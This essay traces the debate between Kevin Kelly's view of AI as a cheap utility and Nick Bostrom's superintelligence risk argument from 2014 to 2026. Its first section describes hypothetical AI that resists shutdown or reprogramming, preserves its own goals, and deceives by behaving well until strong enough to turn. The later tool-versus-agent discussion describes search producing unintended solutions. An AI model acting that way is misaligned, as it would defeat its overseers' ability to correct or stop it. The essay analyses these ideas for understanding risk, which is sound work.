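# Kevin Kelly's forecast of AI as a cheap utility and the argument over superintelligence, 2014 to 2026

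## The case for superintelligence risk as it stood in 2014

Superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, used the term as the title of his 2014 book about what might happen if somebody built one. The book came out in Britain in July and in the United States in September, according to Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014). In October, Kevin Kelly published a very different forecast in the magazine *Wired*. He expected AI to become a cheap, dull service behind ordinary products, as electricity had. Kelly is a technology writer and was *Wired*'s founding editor, according to Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult*.

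The dispute is over whether AI will remain something people buy and direct, or whether machines could one day surpass people so far that people lose control of what happens next. The dispute continues. In November 2025, Kelly appeared on the TWiT podcast episode *Pregnant With 83 Digital Assistants* (2025) to debate why most fears about AI might miss the bigger picture.

### Bostrom's argument, step by step

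Bostrom's conclusion is hedged. In the wording of an argument map, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence. The route to it goes roughly like this:

1. Machines may come to exceed people in virtually all domains. Bostrom gives no date, but thinks human-level machine intelligence has "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century", a line that Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, quotes. Digital minds would also have advantages that brains lack, since people can copy them, edit them and add memory.
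2. The last stretch may go quickly. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at all such activities "could design even better machines", and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" (Gizmodo reprints the passage). It would be the last invention people need ever make, Good added, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often drop that condition.
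3. A large lead in intelligence brings power. The publisher's summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares people with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas.
4. High intelligence does not bring good goals. This is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
5. Very different goals give an agent the same subgoals. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence and names five such subgoals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.
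6. A system may behave well while it is weak and cease to when it is strong. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

The two claims about goals appeared earlier, in Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*, and they are narrower than they sound. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Someone can therefore believe in objective moral facts, and even believe that anybody who fully grasped them would act on them, and still accept the orthogonality thesis, because a machine might plan superbly without being able to grasp moral facts. The thesis has some exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, not what engineers are likely to build, though Bostrom does think a goal like calculating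 digits of pi would be easier to install than humanlike values.

Instrumental convergence has exceptions too. An agent with good advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent that needs other agents' trust may rewrite its goals to earn it. Bostrom's examples fit best when an agent has no serious rivals. He admits that when it does have them, strategy complicates the analysis in ways that nobody fully understands.

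The treacherous turn makes the argument hard to test. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom imagines years in which driverless cars and military robots do less accidental harm as they get smarter. People reasonably infer that smarter means safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sealed environment and release it because it behaves well. But a system with almost any goal would have reason to behave well while people could still stop it. The turn doesn't require the machine to plan a deception. A machine whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might do so in ordinary ways for years, until it is capable enough to work out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more effective.

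A long record of safe and useful AI therefore cannot refute Bostrom's argument. This should also trouble his supporters a little, because the argument then needs some other kind of evidence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in an essay also titled *Superintelligence*, suggested looking for it by running experiments on systems below human level to find out under what conditions they turn harmful.

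### The paperclip maker

Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose a manufacturer installs one. At first it does what a good plant manager would do, such as finding cheaper wire and rescheduling shifts. Output rises, so the owners give it a bigger budget and more computing power. It also improves its own software, because planning better lets it make more paperclips.

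If the owners of an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible decided they had enough, they might shut it down or reprogram it to make staples. Either change would mean far fewer paperclips, so a sufficiently capable planner would have taken steps to prevent both before the owners had any cause for alarm. Its goal also sets no limit on production and does not distinguish people or farmland from other raw material.

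Asking for a fixed number of paperclips does not obviously help. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32. After making them, it could keep collecting resources to count them again and again, because each count makes it slightly more certain that it has met its goal. Bostrom notes that this holds only if the agent loses nothing it values by checking further, and that condition gives a designer at least a starting point.

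Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to stop the paperclip maker somewhere:

| Objection | What must be true of the paperclip maker |
|---|---|
| Intelligence has many dimensions, so no machine will beat people across the board | It never gets better than people at the planning and engineering it would need |
| Progress is slow, or runs into a wall | It improves so gradually that its owners notice and respond |
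| Innovation is spread over many firms | Other machines keep pace and hold it in check |
| AI will remain a tool | It computes a production schedule on request and pursues nothing |
| Clever machines will acquire good values | It drops the paperclip goal as it gets smarter |
| People will correct faults as they appear | It misbehaves early, while people can still switch it off |

Bostrom had anticipated some of these objections. His book has a chapter on tools, and in his 2012 paper he allows that a superintelligence might fall short of full rationality in some domains.

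Several popular objections fail because they address claims the argument doesn't make, such as that a superintelligent machine would be conscious. Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014) mentions a sceptical article from October 2014 by the philosopher John Searle, who devised the "Chinese Room" thought experiment to show that a computer can be very clever without understanding anything. Even if Searle is right, the paperclip maker would still outplan its owners without understanding anything.

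The argument also does not require the AI to be malicious or to have a humanlike mind. Bostrom borrows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would share human tastes. People who picture a power-hungry robot make the same mistake, as do people who assume that a superintelligence would be wise and kind.

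### Doubts about speed and about probability

People who knew the argument well disputed it within weeks. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in July 2014 that "intelligence" is just a name for having many good mental modules, so it can't be improved in one place, and one project couldn't plausibly race ahead of the rest of the world. Brundage adds two other doubts. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology speeds up its progress, which matters because Bostrom's equation for the speed of an intelligence explosion divides effort by difficulty. Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, thought that AI might hit a wall of complexity, perhaps the same one that keeps whales and elephants from being geniuses despite their larger brains. All three objections concern the speed of the explosion or its ceiling, not the claims about goals.

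Goertzel, who was trying to build generally intelligent machines, agreed that superintelligence is very likely possible, that self-improvement is a likely path to it, and that people would find its course hard to predict. But Goertzel disagreed that human extinction is a likely result, and complained that the argument relies too much on the words "in principle". In principle, the laws of thermodynamics allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody worries about that. Goertzel also objected that Bostrom says a "broad spectrum" of agents would seek resources and protect themselves, without saying whether that means 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent. Finally, Goertzel argued that engineers will build a mind, teach it and live alongside it while it grows, rather than pick one at random from all possible minds.

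This is a good objection to the word "default". It is weaker against the claim that the risk deserves work now, because even a small probability of extinction would justify that work. Brundage likewise thought the book demolished the "null hypothesis" that people can go on ignoring the subject, but hardly settled whether a rapid intelligence explosion would happen.

### The public warnings and the Edge exchange

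Most people learned of the argument through its famous endorsers. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes"; Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* cited the tweet in an interview with Bostrom the same month. On 2 December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". According to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, the remark made international headlines. Bill Gates, answering questions on Reddit on 28 January 2015, said he agreed with Musk and did not "understand why some people are not concerned". Musk also gave $10 million for research on AI safety, with $1.5 million intended for a centre under Bostrom. None of the three was an AI researcher, and their warnings added no evidence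 for the argument. Goertzel suspected that Bostrom's book had helped to alarm them.

Earlier remarks by Musk and Hawking had provoked a reply. On 14 November 2014 the website Edge published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*, with comments from scientists and writers. Lanier liked the software but disliked the mythology around it, which he compared to a religion whose believers await an all-powerful being while an elite collects the money. His main example was machine translation, which works because millions of human translators supply the examples without pay, while companies present the product as a free-standing mind.

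Lanier asked readers to imagine cheap drones that kill people, and argued that it makes little difference whether teenagers or an AI send them out, because the drone does the damage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, answered four days later in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that one might as well credit humanity's rule over the planet to its muscles rather than its intelligence. MIRI's answer seems right. It leaves Lanier's complaint about the translators standing, but that complaint is about who gets paid, and the paperclip maker could be built whether or not the translators are paid.

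Some commenters criticized arguments that Bostrom had not made. The physicist Lee Smolin saw nothing behind the worry except an extrapolation of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip. MIRI replied that its case did not rely on Moore's law, and that Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI scientists did (their median answer in a survey gave it an even chance by 2050). The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so only a "parochial alpha-male psychology" would lead anyone to expect clever machines to depose their masters. The first half of his argument is the orthogonality thesis, as MIRI pointed out. Pinker had left out instrumental convergence, the thesis that a machine with no desire for power for its own sake would still seek it, because power helps achieve nearly any goal.

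Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, put the worry in mathematical form. A system that optimises a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k < n of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be terrible. In the factory example, the objective includes the number of paperclips but not the town's water supply. This argument does not require an intelligence explosion, so it is easier to defend than Bostrom's, but it does not by itself establish a risk of extinction. Russell, the co-author of a well-known AI textbook, also set the standard of proof low. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) quotes him as asking only for "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility".

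About a month after the *Wired* article, Kelly commented too, and posted the comment on a personal blog, The Technium, as *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*. AI researchers had told Kelly that the inputs to AI, such as processors and training data, were in many cases growing exponentially. As far as anybody could tell, the resulting intelligence was not, though nobody had a way to measure it. Kelly thought steady progress would leave decades to deal with problems, which Kelly saw as engineering problems. Kelly wrote that AIs had not yet made a decision their creators regretted, and that people would change the algorithms if they did.

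MIRI had a counterexample in the automated trading software that nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital faster than any human could react. The larger problem is that Kelly's plan works only if faults become apparent while people can still fix them, and the treacherous turn gives reason to doubt that they will.

Kelly considered whether an AI might stop its makers from altering its program, and judged it unlikely because it is "unclear how an unalterable program is an advantage to an AI". Bostrom's answer is that an agent that lets people change its goal will probably fail to achieve the goal it has now. Kelly came close to the same answer a few sentences later, when he observed that evolution seems to have made human minds hard to reprogram and that AIs "may need the same self-protection".

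## Kelly's picture of AI as a cheap utility, 2014 to 2016

Kelly's confidence that people would simply correct an AI they didn't like makes more sense given what he expected AI to be. He had described this a few weeks earlier in the *Wired* article "The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World" (27 October 2014). History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs that Finally Unleased AI on the World* reprints long passages from the article. The fullest summary is by Wladawsky-Berger (2014), a former IBM executive who shared Kelly's view of AI as a tool.

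### From cheap chips to a few large suppliers

Kelly's forecast rests on an explanation of why AI had started to work after decades of disappointment. Neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI, date from the 1950s. They consist of many simple units that affect one another, so a computer has to calculate many of them at once, but ordinary processors did one thing at a time. Chips developed for video games could do many things at once, and by 2005 they were cheap. Kelly (2016) writes in *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs*, an excerpt from his later book, that Andrew Ng's team at Stanford realized in 2009 that these chips could also run neural networks. A calculation that had taken several weeks then took a day.

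The other two breakthroughs were data and algorithms. Kelly wrote that even the best program has to play at least a thousand games of chess before it gets good, and that the web now supplied examples of nearly everything. Researchers had learned to stack a network in layers, so that one layer might pick out an eye, the next a pair of eyes and a later one a whole face.

Kelly expected AI to keep improving as long as computing power, data and algorithms did. This part of the forecast has held up very well. The language models behind today's chatbots came from far more chips, far more data and better algorithms, and nobody first had to work out what intelligence is.

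Kelly expected AI to be sold like Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to firms that don't want to run their own machines. Customers would get AI over the internet, with "as much IQ as you want but no more than you need". Few firms would have to invent any AI themselves, so he thought the business plans of the next 10,000 start-ups were easy to forecast: "Take X and add AI."

Kelly expected few suppliers. He argued that an AI with more users collects more data and gets smarter, which attracts more users, until the leader "overwhelms any upstart competitors". The likely result was "an oligarchy of two or three large, general-purpose cloud-based commercial intelligences". Kelly also thought that 99 per cent of the AI people dealt with would be narrowly specialised, presumably running on the few general systems. A *New York Times* columnist, in Business Standard's *Our machine masters*,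 was alarmed by the prospect of so few suppliers. This worry follows from Kelly's forecast and doesn't depend on superintelligence. The columnist noted that the ten biggest websites had already gone from 31 per cent of US page views in 2001 to 75 per cent in 2010, and feared that engineers at a few companies would now gain a vast and hidden power to steer other people's choices.

Kelly (2010) had already proposed a more radical version of the idea in *A New Kind of Mind*. He suggested applying "mindfulness wherever we now apply electricity", and expected people to waste it on silly things, as they had wasted earlier kinds of power. But he thought the change would be hundreds of times more disruptive than electrification, and he imagined AI as "the kind of synthetic mind that learns and improves itself". Self-improvement is the starting point of Good's intelligence explosion. By 2014 Kelly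 had kept only a milder feedback loop, in which customers' data improve the product, and he described AI as "supremely boring".

### Smart, focused and not conscious

Kelly expected this AI to be benign mainly because customers would want it to be. They would want what he called "artificial smartness", which is focused, measurable and specific. He wanted a self-driving car to concentrate on the road, and a medical version of Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to be "maniacal in its work", with no grievances or regrets to distract them. He thought self-awareness would only get in the way, so engineers might have to prevent it, and firms would advertise their best AI services as "consciousness-free".

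He also expected AI to make people better at things, partly because it would think differently from them. IBM had given Watson recipes, nutritional facts and research on flavour, and Kelly had eaten some of the dishes it came up with, including a Swiss-Thai asparagus quiche that he called "not bad". Chess gave him better evidence. Cheap chess programs had not discouraged people from playing. There were more than twice as many grandmasters as when IBM's Deep Blue first beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the top-ranked player, Magnus Carlsen, had trained with programs.

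Kelly gave superintelligence half a sentence, writing that the coming AI would be neither the "potentially homicidal" HAL 9000 of the film *2001* nor "a Singularitan rapture of superintelligence". (The singularity is the idea that self-improving machines will bring change too fast for anyone to foresee.) He gave no reason in the article for ruling out either. Even Bostrom's paperclip maker could be sold as consciousness-free, and it is as inhumanly focused on its job as Kelly wanted the car to be. Kelly didn't discuss how much the machine can do or how far ahead it plans, which determine whether such focus is safe.

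### The book and the TED talk

Viking published Kelly's book *The Inevitable* in 2016. Its chapter "Cognifying" repeats much of the article and expands it with a new verb, a list of possible kinds of mind, many more examples of things people might add AI to, and a discussion of robots and jobs. Kelly advised workers to race with the machines, not against them.

Tom Abeles, reviewing the book in Foresight International's *Is Resistance Futile?*, says that Kelly foresaw a singularity, but only the softer version, in which intelligence exists in the internet together with the human minds connected to it. Abeles disliked the book's advice to embrace what is coming, and thought Kelly had ignored how addictive an AI-driven internet could be.

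Kelly made the electricity comparison most clearly in a TED talk the same year, *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*. He said that a farmer once took a hand pump, added electricity and had an electric pump. Now somebody could add AI and have a smart pump, and a million such steps would make a second industrial revolution. He told the audience that anyone could already buy AI from Google at six cents for 100 requests.

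Kelly also argued in the talk that people can steer the specifics of a technology, but only if they embrace the general trend, which he considered inevitable. He compared this to a raindrop running down into a valley, which will certainly go down even though nobody can predict its path. In the same way, he said, telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not.

### How the business forecasts turned out

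AI did become cheap, at least for a fixed level of quality. Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of language model performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. AI also spread about as widely as Kelly expected. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and PPC Land reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Kelly thought AI would be almost invisible behind other products, and much of it is, but more than a billion people now also use chatbots directly.

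Kelly also predicted in the article that "by 2024, Google's main product will not be search but AI." He thought Google was using search to improve its AI, rather than AI to improve search. Judged by revenue, he was wrong. Google's search advertising brought in just under $200 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), out of roughly $350 billion for its parent company, Alphabet. Google's cloud division, which sells AI to other firms along with storage and computing, brought in about $43 billion.

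Quotewise's *By 2026, Google's main product will not be search but AI* has the same sentence with a later year and no source. The two-year extension would fit a book that came out two years after the article. Kelly's forecast looks more accurate with the later date. By May 2026, Google's search bar was giving people AI-written answers instead of links, as On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* describes, so a user could fairly call the product AI. But AI became the way Google does search and did not replace search as a business.

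Kelly was right about the size of the AI oligarchy but probably wrong about how it would form. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third. Two of those companies did not exist when Kelly wrote that a leader's growing mass of users would overwhelm any upstart. The best Chinese models are only some months behind, and many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without renting from the oligarchy.

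Having many users may even help a leader's rivals, because a company that sells answers to everybody also sells them to its competitors. Chinese firms have trained models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one US official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

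AI is not boring yet. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. Capital B reported that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. People make much the same complaints about power stations, so Kelly's comparison of AI with electricity is still more accurate than his description of it as boring.

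### Doctors, chess players and the machines that help them

"Dr. Watson" never became the diagnostician Kelly imagined. IBM sold the data and analytics business of Watson Health to an investment firm, Francisco Partners, in 2022. Other companies' systems did learn to diagnose. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases the system was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47. Kelly was right, then, that a machine would get very good at this. (He did not foresee that anyone would market it as superintelligence. By Bostrom's definition it isn't, since it covers a single domain.)

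But Kelly had made a further claim. In the TED talk he said that the best diagnostician was neither a doctor nor an AI but the two as a team, and that the same was true in chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, separate two things that this claim runs together. Let P(H) be how well a person performs alone, P(A) how well the AI does alone, and P(H+A) how well they do together:

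- Augmentation is P(H+A) − P(H). It is positive if the AI helps the person.
- Synergy is P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}. It is positive only if the team beats whichever partner is better alone.

Kelly's argument depended on people and AI doing better together than either did alone, and his best-known evidence for this was weaker than it looked. He wrote that in a 2014 chess tournament called the Freestyle Battle, teams of people and programs ("centaurs") had won 53 games and programs alone had won 42. The numbers seem to come from *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, a report by the tournament's director (Nickel, 2014), which gives the score as 53.5 to 42.5 after 18 of 29 rounds. That score counts points, including half a point for each draw. The centaurs had won 24 games and lost 13, and the other 59 were draws.

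They had also played White, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored about 65 per cent with White and about 44 per cent with Black, so an even split of colours would have cut their lead a little further. The centaurs were therefore only slightly ahead in 2014, and they were level with Cryptic, a private program running on powerful hardware, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

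The centaurs' lead didn't last. A program called Zor won a big freestyle tournament in 2017, and the best centaur came third. In correspondence chess, where players may take weeks over a move and most events let them consult programs, draws are now "nearly inevitable" at the highest ratings, according to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025). Ciancarini and Pareschi explain that a stronger machine makes the partnership less useful because the person has fewer chances to improve on its choice and just as many to make it worse. For example, in the Microsoft figures the system is right 83 per cent of the time, so a doctor with the power to overrule it can help in 17 cases out of 100 and do harm in the other 83.

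Chess doesn't seem to be a special case, even though it is only one game, with fixed rules and complete information. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that teaming up brought a gain of 0.46 when the person was the stronger partner and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was.

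*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, found the same pattern in a much larger set of studies. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and trailed the better partner by 0.35. Results varied a lot around these averages, and MIT Sloan points out that the 2024 study found better prospects in content-creation tasks.

Some evidence favours Kelly. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and machines make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. This method pools several opinions, though, while Kelly pictured one professional using a machine. It is also unclear how long the advantage will last, since a person's vote helps only while the machines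 still make many mistakes that people don't.

Later evidence supports his other point about chess, that programs make human players better. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any person, and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then played better without its help. AI can evidently teach very well, but that is no reason to let the human rather than the program choose the moves.

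### Does a utility stay safe?

The word "utility" describes how customers pay for something, but not what they are buying. Electric current can start a fire, but it has no goals. A paperclip maker does have a goal, and renting it out by the hour would not change that goal. To conclude that AI sold as a utility would be safe, Kelly also had to assume that it would remain tool AI, which is software that answers or computes on request and pursues no goals of its own. The alternative is an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world as it does so.

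Bostrom's book gives two reasons to doubt that a very capable software tool would remain just a tool. Both arise because such software would have to search for solutions nobody had specified in advance. First, it may find a solution that meets the request but that nobody wanted. In a real experiment Bostrom cites, researchers used a search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning design contained a makeshift radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers and passed them on. Although the program had no desires, its solution went outside the problem the researchers thought they had set. Second, a good enough search program has to plan which possibilities to try first and how to get the computing power to try them. It has then begun to act like an agent, even though nobody decided to build one.

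In practice, agents did not have to appear by accident, because customers wanted them. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that a tool has to wait for a person to approve each step, and people are slow and expensive, so a firm that lets the software act has an advantage over one that doesn't. The findings on teams show that when the machine is the stronger partner, a person who checks its choices also tends to lower the quality of the result. Kelly was counting on commerce to keep people involved, but firms have commercial reasons to remove them.

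Suppliers now sell agents through the same metered services as everything else. Kelly correctly predicted the metering, but he did not describe agents like these. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

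There is still a good case for Kelly's view, and K. Eric Drexler made a version of it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Even very advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each limited in task, budget and duration. The paperclip manufacturer might rent one service to schedule shifts, another to order wire and a third to check the other two. None of them has a goal that depends on how many paperclips exist next year. The supplier keeps logs and can cut off the account, the customer leaves if the service goes wrong, and a court may award damages if it causes harm. Electricity was dangerous too, and fuses, inspectors and insurers made it routine. Bostrom's argument does not show that this arrangement is impossible.

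This arrangement might not last, because each of those limits means extra work or expense for the manufacturer. Using one agent to order the wire, set the shifts and negotiate with the bank saves the trouble of connecting three services and the wages of whoever connects them. Lawsuits and lost customers also come only after the damage, which is adequate for a flooded town but not for a harm that leaves nobody alive to sue.

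Kelly's raindrop comparison is a fair way to frame the remaining dispute, which is whether the move from tools to agents was inevitable. If the move was one of the specifics, like the iPhone, people could have avoided it. But all the leading suppliers made it within a few years of one another, which suggests that it was inevitable. People may still be able to choose how much money an agent can spend, how long it runs and who can stop it. Kelly's case for a safe utility now depends on those limits holding even where loosening them would be profitable.

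## The 2017 essay on whether intelligence is one scale

Kelly dismissed superintelligence in 2014 without giving a reason. In April 2017 he gave five reasons in an essay for the online magazine Backchannel that appears on The Technium as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He wrote that people at his talks kept asking whether AI would take their jobs and then wipe them out, and that nine of the best-informed people in the field had recently agreed on a conference panel that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far off.

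Kelly did not name the conference, but it was almost certainly a meeting at Asilomar, California, that January. The organiser's programme (Future of Life Institute, 2017) lists a panel of exactly nine: Bostrom, Musk, Russell, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the AI researchers Demis Hassabis and Bart Selman, the philosopher David Chalmers, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the writer Sam Harris, who discussed the subject with Kelly that July. The question in the programme was conditional: what would be likely to follow if somebody developed human-level general AI?

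Kelly thought the fear of a takeover rested on five assumptions that nobody had evidence for, and he answered with five "heresies":

| | Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| 2 | People will make AI a general-purpose intelligence like their own | People do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
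| 3 | Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit any attempt to reproduce human thought in another material |
| 4 | Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| 5 | An exploding superintelligence could solve most problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The assumption and counterclaim in the first row don't quite match, because the assumption is about speed and the counterclaim is about whether there is anything to measure. (Kelly discusses speed under the fourth heading.) If the first two counterclaims are right and no machine can be smarter than people in general, the other three hardly matter.

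### The ladder and the squirrel

Kelly criticized a graph in Bostrom's book that puts intelligence on a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other. He compared it to the old idea of evolution as a ladder, with fish at the bottom and people at the top. He wrote that a better picture of evolution is a disk that the biologist David Hillis devised from DNA, with the earliest life in the middle and every living species on the rim. Each species has some three billion years of ancestors that reproduced, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person.

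He then challenged readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in most other ways. Machines are similarly uneven, as a calculator excels at arithmetic and nothing else. Kelly therefore preferred to call AI alien rather than smarter.

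The disk supports Kelly's argument less than he wanted, because species with equally long ancestries can still differ in ability. Cheetahs, for example, are faster than tortoises. The squirrel is better evidence, because its mind is far ahead of ours in one respect and far behind in nearly all the others.

To show how varied minds could be, Kelly repeated a list of 26 possible minds from *The Inevitable*. It includes a hive mind that doesn't know it is one, a mind so slow that fast minds fail to notice it, and a mind devoted to improving its owner's mind and useless to anybody else. Parts of the list are hard to reconcile with the essay's argument. One entry is a general problem-solver without self-awareness, although the second counterclaim denies that minds can be general. Several entries are minds that can imagine or build a "greater" mind, which makes sense only if some minds are greater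 than others. One of these can build a greater mind, which builds a still greater one, and so on, the process I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

### Three minds and three abilities

Some made-up scores show which part of the first counterclaim is right:

| | Memory | Planning | Making sense of a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Machine A | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Machine B | 9 | 8 | 9 |

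Whether Machine A is smarter than the person depends on how the three abilities are weighted. The machine leads by 20 points to 18 if they count equally, but the person leads by 26 to 23 if pictures count double. No set of weights is correct, so neither can be called smarter overall, and Kelly is right about minds like these. The two machines can't be ranked against each other either, because A has the better memory and B is better at everything else.

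But Machine B beats the person at all three. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be its scores and p₁, p₂ and p₃ the person's. Each bᵢ is greater than the matching pᵢ, so w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ is greater than w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ for any positive weights. Machine B therefore scores higher however much memory matters compared with planning. So even if not every pair of minds can be ranked, one mind may still be smarter than people in a clear sense.

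Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, responded to Kelly's essay in CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (2017) by arguing that one person can be better than another overall even when ability has many dimensions. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing and several batting skills, and every major-league centre fielder is better at the position than Felten because he is much better at all of them. Felten added that all five of Kelly's counterclaims could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because it would have to outperform people but need not be humanlike or unlimited. He expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, rather than at a single moment.

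One of Felten's readers objected that everybody knows what skills a centre fielder needs, but nobody has such a good list for intelligence. That's fair, but it doesn't help Kelly much, because he readily said that machines already exceed people in certain dimensions, and the baseball comparison only requires them to do so in enough dimensions.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale either. It requires a system to "greatly" exceed people in "virtually all" domains, so the system could still be worse than them at something. "Greatly" implies some idea of distance within each domain, but the definition doesn't require combining the domains into one score.

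Bostrom had written as if intelligence were the kind of ladder Kelly criticized. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote passages in which he describes a system that starts far below "the human baseline", reaches it, then matches all of humanity combined, and ends up at "strong superintelligence". Bostrom also mentions that bats beat people at sonar and calculators beat them at arithmetic, so he already recognized the uneven abilities that Kelly illustrated with the squirrel. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a graph of intelligence growing exponentially needs a single quantity on its vertical axis. Kelly's objection therefore seriously weakens the idea of the intelligence explosion as a single curve, but it barely affects the definition of superintelligence.

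Kelly's better argument is about odds. If a machine had an even chance of beating people at each ability, independently of the others, it would beat them at all of three abilities one time in eight, and at all of twenty about one time in a million. Minds like Machine B will therefore be very rare if abilities are numerous and unrelated. They will also be very rare if improving one ability makes another worse, but common if abilities tend to improve together.

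### Does every design trade one ability for another?

Kelly's second counterclaim is that generality requires tradeoffs. He described human intelligence as a very specific bundle of skills that evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, and placed it in a corner of the space of possible minds. He thought an engineer could build a Swiss-army-knife mind, but it would do many things passably and none very well. Specialists would always beat it, he argued, because "you cannot optimize every dimension".

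Even if a general machine loses to the best chess program, it may still beat every person at chess, and a superintelligence only has to outperform people. Designers also face a trade-off only when a design is already near its limits. A maker of racing bicycles may have to choose between lighter and stronger, but anyone can make a rusty old bicycle both lighter and stronger. Kelly's argument works only if people are already close to the best that any mind could be.

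The blogger Kaura gave reasons to doubt that in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and to Erik Hoel, who had expanded Kelly's argument. Kaura accepts that trade-offs are real and that no mind can be good at everything, but argues that many of the limits on brains come from having a body. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy and has to get rid of heat, and neurons much smaller than ours would start to fire at random. People also evolved to get along in groups, where being likeable is sometimes more useful than being right. A machine has none of these limits, so it can give up many things that we can't.

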